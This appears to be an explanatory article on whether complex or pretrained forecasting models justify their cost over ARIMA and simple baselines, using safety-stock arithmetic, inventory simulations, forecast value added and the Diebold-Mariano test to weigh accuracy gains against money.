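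Monitoring takes about the same work for either model as long as nothing goes wrong. A program can compare each month's error with that of the seasonal naive forecast and alert someone when the model does worse. If the model is ARIMA, the analyst can then check its orders, weights and residuals. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that TimesFM-3 offers nothing comparable to inspect, so the analyst can only change the inputs or try another model.

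Explaining forecasts to their users also takes time. A manager who questions an ARIMA forecast can see how much each past month and past error contributed to it. With a neural network, an analyst can remove a planned promotion and rerun the model, which shows how the forecast changes but not why. In regulated businesses that have to justify their forecasts, being able to explain them may matter more than a few percent of accuracy.

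AI coding tools may have reduced the programming work, but the evidence is thin. Soni and colleagues used Claude and Gemini to help write their analysis code, and Ebrahim and colleagues used a language model to help with their simulations. Both teams checked the results themselves, but neither reports how much time the tools saved. The tools probably help most with building custom networks and input tables for boosted trees, since a standard ARIMA or pretrained model needs only a few lines of code. A firm can get better figures from its own trial by recording the hours staff spend on each model, including time spent correcting forecasts after launch.

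## When is a more accurate forecast worth the money?

A firm that records staff hours and computing bills knows what a forecasting model costs. To decide whether to pay, it also needs to know how much money smaller errors would save. A more complex model repays its cost when

$$N \times S > C$$

Here *N* is the number of series, *S* is the yearly saving per series, and *C* is the added yearly cost compared with the model the firm would otherwise use. *C* covers licences, computing, staff time and a yearly share of the set-up cost. Much of this cost stays the same whether the firm forecasts 50 products or 5,000, while the total saving grows with every product. *S* is harder to estimate, but a firm that holds stock can start with its safety stock.

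### A safety-stock example

Safety stock is the extra stock a firm holds in case sales exceed the forecast. The textbook formula is

$$\text{safety stock} = z\,\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the monthly forecast errors (their spread) and *L* is the lead time in months. The factor *z* depends on the service level, the share of months in which the firm aims not to run out. For 95% it is 1.645. (The 1.96 in a 95% prediction interval leaves 2.5% on each side, but a shop runs out on only one side.)

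Take an item with an error spread of 100 units, a lead time of one month and a unit cost of $20. Capital, space, insurance and waste cost the firm 20% of the stock's value each year. The safety stock is 1.645 × 100, or 164.5 units. It is worth $3,290 and costs $658 a year to hold.

A 5% smaller spread saves 5% of that, or $32.90 a year. Five percent is about the M4 winner's lead over automatic ARIMA on monthly data. Suppose the complex model costs an extra $60,000 a year, the price of 1,000 hours of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. The firm needs 60,000/32.90, or about 1,824 such items, to break even. With 200 items, it would save $6,580 a year, for a net loss of over $53,000.

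A pretrained model that adds only $5,000 a year would break even at 152 items. The baseline matters just as much. With four years of monthly M4 history, Chronos-2's error was 7% below automatic ARIMA's but only 0.3% below that of an average of three standard models. If the spread fell by 0.3%, the saving would be about $2 an item, and it would take about 30,000 items to cover an added cost of $60,000.

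Improving the forecast of one large series can save as much as improving the forecasts of many small ones. Suppose a firm forecasts only its total revenue, with a monthly error spread of $500,000, and keeps a cash reserve of 1.645 times that spread. At a financing cost of 8%, the reserve costs $65,800 a year. Reducing the spread by 5% saves $3,290 a year, which equals the saving on 100 of the stock items and would pay for about 55 hours of the analyst's time.

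The square root in the formula assumes that errors in successive months are independent, which they usually aren't. In the airline model with θ = −0.4, where 60% of each shock carries over, a spread of 100 units one month ahead grows to 290 for the three-month total, compared with 173 under the square-root rule. The item then needs 67% more safety stock than the rule gives, and a 5% smaller spread saves $95 a year. A firm with long lead times should therefore measure its errors on total sales over the lead time.

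### Margins and lost sales

The $658 covers only the cost of holding stock, but running out costs money too. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, give a formula for the total when a firm holds the cheapest amount of safety stock:

$$\text{monthly cost} = \sigma\,(b+h)\,\varphi(z), \qquad \Phi(z)=\frac{b}{b+h}$$

Here *h* is the cost of holding one unit for a month, 33 cents in the example, and *b* is the cost of being one unit short. Φ(*z*) is the service level and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*. The formula assumes normally distributed errors and customers who wait for late stock, so it is only approximate for lost sales. With *b* set to the profit lost on each missing unit, it gives:

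| Profit lost per unit short | Cheapest service level | Yearly cost | Saving from a 5% smaller spread | Items needed to cover $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 85.7% | $632 | $32 | 1,900 |
| $6.33 | 95.0% | $825 | $41 | 1,450 |
| $20 | 98.4% | $997 | $50 | 1,200 |
| $40 | 99.2% | $1,092 | $55 | 1,100 |

When the profit lost on each missed sale rises twentyfold, the saving from a more accurate forecast less than doubles. A firm with more to lose on each sale holds more stock, so it seldom runs out whichever model it uses.

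This result depends on the firm having chosen the right service level. If each missing unit costs $40 and the firm still aims for 95%, stock and shortages together cost about $1,669 a year. A 5% smaller spread would save $83, while raising the service level to 99.2% with the same forecasts would save $577. In simulations on M5 data, Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, similarly found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, but a better stock policy could lower them more. It makes sense to check the service levels before buying a model.

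### Do accuracy gains reach the stockroom?

Petropoulos, Wang and Disney tested this on 334 monthly industry series from M3. They forecast up to a year ahead from successive months, starting with 36 months of history. In their simulation, a firm ordered enough each month to cover forecast demand over the lead time plus safety stock. They then combined holding cost, swings in orders and the service level achieved into one stock score, measured relative to the average method. Lower is better:

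| Method | MASE | Stock score |
|---|---|---|
| MAPA | 0.832 | 0.930 |
| Theta | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 0.827 | 0.962 |
| Single smoothing | 0.865 | 0.976 |
| ETS | 0.851 | 0.991 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.880 | 1.004 |
| Holt-Winters smoothing | 0.960 | 1.183 |
| Naive, seasonally adjusted | 0.945 | 1.819 |

MAPA forecasts a series as monthly totals, two-monthly totals and so on up to yearly totals, then combines the forecasts. It had the best stock score by a statistically significant margin, but the differences among the methods from Theta to ARIMA were not significant. Methods that were much less accurate also had worse stock scores. Averaging ARIMA with ETS lowered ARIMA's MASE by 6% and its stock score by 4%, so most of the accuracy gain carried over to stock management. Service levels fell short of their targets, partly because the actual forecast errors weren't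 normally distributed.

Order swings account for much of the naive method's poor score. In this system, each order equals the latest month's demand plus the change in forecast demand over the whole lead time. If a good month raises a 12-month forecast by 5 units a month, the order rises by 60 units on top of the extra sales. With a 12-month lead time, the variance of these forecast changes was 88 times that of demand for the naive method, 22 times for ARIMA and 11 times for MAPA. Suppliers face larger swings in demand than the shops do, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect.

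### The cost of changing forecasts

Even an accurate forecast can cause expense if it keeps changing. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) distinguishes vertical stability, which concerns successive forecasts of the same month, from horizontal stability, which concerns the forecasts for different months made on one date. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) describes a measure of the vertical kind that Pritularga and Kourentzes proposed in 2024:

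$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sqrt{\mathrm{var}_h\left(\hat{y}_{t\mid t-h}\right)}$$

The measure is the standard deviation of the forecasts made for month *t* at different horizons *h*, averaged over *n* months. If a shop forecasts December sales of 150 in September, 170 in October and 160 in November, the standard deviation for December is 10. Pritularga and Kourentzes tested the measure on simulated demand and on a consumer-goods manufacturer's data. It correlated only weakly with accuracy, and including it when choosing a model could improve inventory performance.

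*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) warns that unstable forecasts can force expensive changes to supply plans and reduce trust in the system. A firm can track this instability at little cost by saving every forecast it makes, including the ones it later replaces.

### Evidence from shops and spare parts

The link between accuracy and money looks weaker in daily retail data. Robette (2023), in *Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?*, fed M5 forecasts into a simulated ordering process. Demand Planning, a trade site, reports the results for 9.4 million cases, simulated with weekly orders, a three-day lead time, and assumed pack sizes and margins. A more accurate forecast made no financial difference in 80% of cases, helped in 12.6% and hurt in 7.3%. The losses offset 39% of the dollar gains, so better accuracy still produced a net gain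 before subtracting the cost of achieving it.

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated several ordering rules on M5 data. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method wasn't always the best choice, especially for items with occasional sales and short lead times, probably because a forecast slightly too high then does less damage than one slightly too low. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) reports that, also on M5 data, forecast combinations tuned only for accuracy did poorly on holding stock.

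*Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) found a larger benefit from complex models. It used sales from one food department in M5's California stores and charged 1 for each unit left over and 5 for each unit short. With forecasts from a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in stretches of past sales, these charges came to 3.67 a day, 14% less than with ARIMA. But the ARIMA model didn't account for weekly patterns, and the test covered only 28 days.

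Each order also equaled the forecast, with no safety stock, and even the best model met only 63% of demand. With those charges, the cheapest order is one that covers demand 83% of the time, so forecasting high can reduce costs. The network and one of the boosted-tree models had the same average error, 1.293 units, but ordering from the network's forecasts cost 5% less because fewer of its errors were shortages. Adding suitable safety stock to each model's orders would show more clearly what its accuracy was worth.

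For spare parts, more accurate forecasting methods can give worse service. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 methods on a logistics firm's records, where 70% of the monthly figures were zero. They counted an order as filled only if every part in it was available. If five parts are each available 95% of the time, independently, a customer who needs all five gets a complete order only 77% of the time. Across the methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.555.

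Chin and colleagues link this mismatch to methods that forecast too much demand and so add extra stock. The firm could get similar protection by raising *z*, so the result is no reason to prefer an inaccurate forecast. Few of the parts had seasonal demand, which also limits what the result implies for monthly sales. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in simulated spare-parts data, where the most accurate models didn't necessarily have the lowest costs.

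Some firms do report large gains. Foresight reports that the furniture retailer Wayfair, which won a 2025 award for forecasting in practice, reduced its errors and made its forecasts more stable, with a financial effect in the tens of millions of dollars. Wayfair forecasts monthly demand for millions of products, so the gain is probably on the order of $10 per product. Award winners aren't typical firms, but the break-even rule favours a complex model when a firm makes a small gain on each of a great many products.

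### Why a gain may never show up

A better forecast reduces stock only if the firm bases its reserve on the size of its forecast errors. Suppose the firm in the first example always keeps 164.5 units in reserve, and the error spread falls from 100 to 95 units. The holding cost stays at $658, but customers get better service because the average shortage falls from about 2.1 units a month to 1.6. Over a year the firm sells almost six more units, which adds about $12 in profit at $2 a unit, or $230 at $40 a unit.

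Pack sizes can cancel the benefit of a more accurate forecast. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, gives the example of a shop that sells 3 units in a week. A forecast of 4 is better than one of 6, but if the shop has no stock and can order only in packs of 8, it orders one pack either way. At one European retailer, only 18% of 929 products could be ordered singly, and the most common pack size was 12. Kolassa expects accuracy to matter more during promotions, when sales can be much larger than a pack. Walmart relies little on promotions, so the M5 simulations may understate the value of accuracy at other retailers.

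A company can also skip the separate forecast and train a model to predict the order quantity directly. Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute (2025) tried this at three large Belgian food companies. It could save substantial amounts on smooth series but increase costs on erratic ones.

Managers can also undo an improvement by changing the forecast. Kolassa notes that a few very bad forecasts among millions can make people distrust the whole system and then adjust its forecasts or write their own. Some of these changes help. For example, a salesperson may know about a large order that isn't in the data. The firm needs to measure whether the changes help on average.

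### Forecast value added

Forecast value added (FVA) is the change in error caused by one step of the forecasting process. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) compares each step with the one before it and with a naive forecast. If the naive forecast has an error of 50%, the statistical model 40% and the managers' final version 42%, the model adds 10 percentage points of accuracy and the managers' changes remove 2. In an analysis at the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid, the model added 5 points over the naive forecast and the managers' changes removed 2.

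Adding costs to the comparison connects it with the break-even rule. These figures are invented:

| Step | Error | Change from the step before | Added yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | – | – |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 16.0% | 4.0 points better | $3,000 |
| Pretrained model | 15.5% | 0.5 points better | $5,000 |
| Managers' changes | 16.5% | 1.0 point worse | $12,000 |

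This firm should first deal with the managers' changes to the forecasts, because they cost more than the pretrained model and reduce accuracy by twice as much as the model improves it. The mattress maker Tempur-Pedic stopped requiring its salespeople to adjust every forecast and challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. Pointless changes then became less common.

The usual naive forecast in FVA repeats the latest value. Gilliland warns against using this forecast for planning when it changes too much. If sales are 1,000 in the last week of one year and 100 in the first week of the next, the planned weekly volume for the whole year falls by 90%. For monthly sales with a yearly pattern, seasonal naive is a fairer baseline and a steadier fallback. Gilliland also cautions that small differences may be due to chance and that averages can hide products on which the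 model does worse than the naive forecast.

Managers' knowledge can also be an input to the model. In *How to improve accessories sales forecasting of a medium-sized Swiss enterprise?*, Ramosaj, Ramosaj and Widmer (2024) used four years of monthly data from one firm to forecast its 2022 sales of accessories and spare parts. Seasonal ARIMA with the account managers' forecasts as an outside variable was more accurate than the machine-learning models in the study. The software could estimate how much weight to give those forecasts. But the researchers tried several outside variables and had only one test year, so the best model's accuracy may be partly due to luck.

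### A trial a firm can run

Suppose that in December 2026 a firm has 48 months of sales for 500 products, ending in November, and orders stock one month ahead. It could run this trial:

1. Forecast every product with seasonal naive, ETS, automatic ARIMA and the average of ETS and ARIMA.
2. Add one global model trained on all 500 products, such as LightGBM, and one pretrained model, such as Chronos-2.
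3. Start with 36 months of data, forecast the next month, add that month's sales and repeat. This gives 12 test months, all of them after Chronos-2's release.
4. Use the first six test months to choose settings and pick one of the two complex models. Keep the last six for a final comparison with the best simple method.
5. Put each forecast through the firm's own ordering rule, with its real pack sizes, lead times and costs. Set each model's safety stock from its earlier errors and aim for the same service level.
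6. Record error, stock, lost sales, changes to orders, and staff hours, then apply the break-even rule.

The simulation in step 5 takes the most work, but a spreadsheet may be enough for a simple ordering rule. *Using Simulation to Determine When Forecast Accuracy Matters* (Kolassa, 2023) provides a framework for such simulations and argues that a firm can judge the value of accuracy only through the decision that uses the forecast. If lead times are longer than a month, the firm should test forecasts of total sales over the lead time. It can start with its most valuable products, since a more accurate forecast for cheap items sold in large packs may never change an order.

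### Could the difference be luck?

Suppose the complex model lowers the firm's stock and shortage costs by an average of $3,000 a month over the 12 test months, but the monthly difference varies with a standard deviation of $10,000. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks whether such an average is large compared with its likely random variation. For each month, the firm subtracts the new model's loss from the old model's to get a difference, *d*. The loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or a sum of money. The test statistic is

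$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)}}$$

where *n* is the number of forecasts, *h* is the horizon, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γ<sub>k</sub> is the covariance between differences *k* months apart. For one-month forecasts, the sum drops out. The standard error is 10,000/√12, or $2,887, so the statistic is 1.04. On a large sample it would have to exceed 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. With only 12 months, a common correction shrinks the statistic slightly and raises the threshold to 2.20. At this rate the firm would need about 43 months of tests.

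Forecasts three months ahead overlap, so one surprise affects several of them. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5 one month apart and 0.25 two months apart, the same $3,000 gives a statistic of only 0.66. Testing many products doesn't solve the problem, because their results aren't independent. The firm should add up the costs across products for each month before running the test, which leaves it with 12 observations rather than 6,000.

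When a result falls below the threshold, the best estimate is still a saving of $36,000 a year, so the result doesn't prove that the models are equally good. Trying the new model is reasonable if it costs an extra $500 a year and is easy to abandon, but not if it costs an extra $60,000, which is more than the estimated saving.

That estimate is trustworthy only if the firm didn't choose the model based on its results in the same months. Suppose it tests ten complex models that are all exactly as good as the old one, and their results are independent. The best of the ten will appear to save about $4,400 a month, or $53,000 a year, by luck alone. If the firm tests each for an improvement at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Real models' results are usually correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

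Public contests have the same problem. Kolassa describes "overfitting to the leaderboard", in which entrants gain by submitting unusually variable forecasts because only the top places count. In the spare-parts study, Chin and colleagues ranked their methods across 31 types of demand. The average ranks of the top 20 methods were all within 9.1 places of one another, less than the 10.9 places needed for a statistically significant difference between two methods.

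This is why the trial has only two complex models and sets aside six months of data for the final comparison. Those months aren't used to choose the model, so the choice can't inflate the estimate based on them, though using only six months makes that estimate less precise. Each further month of running both models adds evidence.
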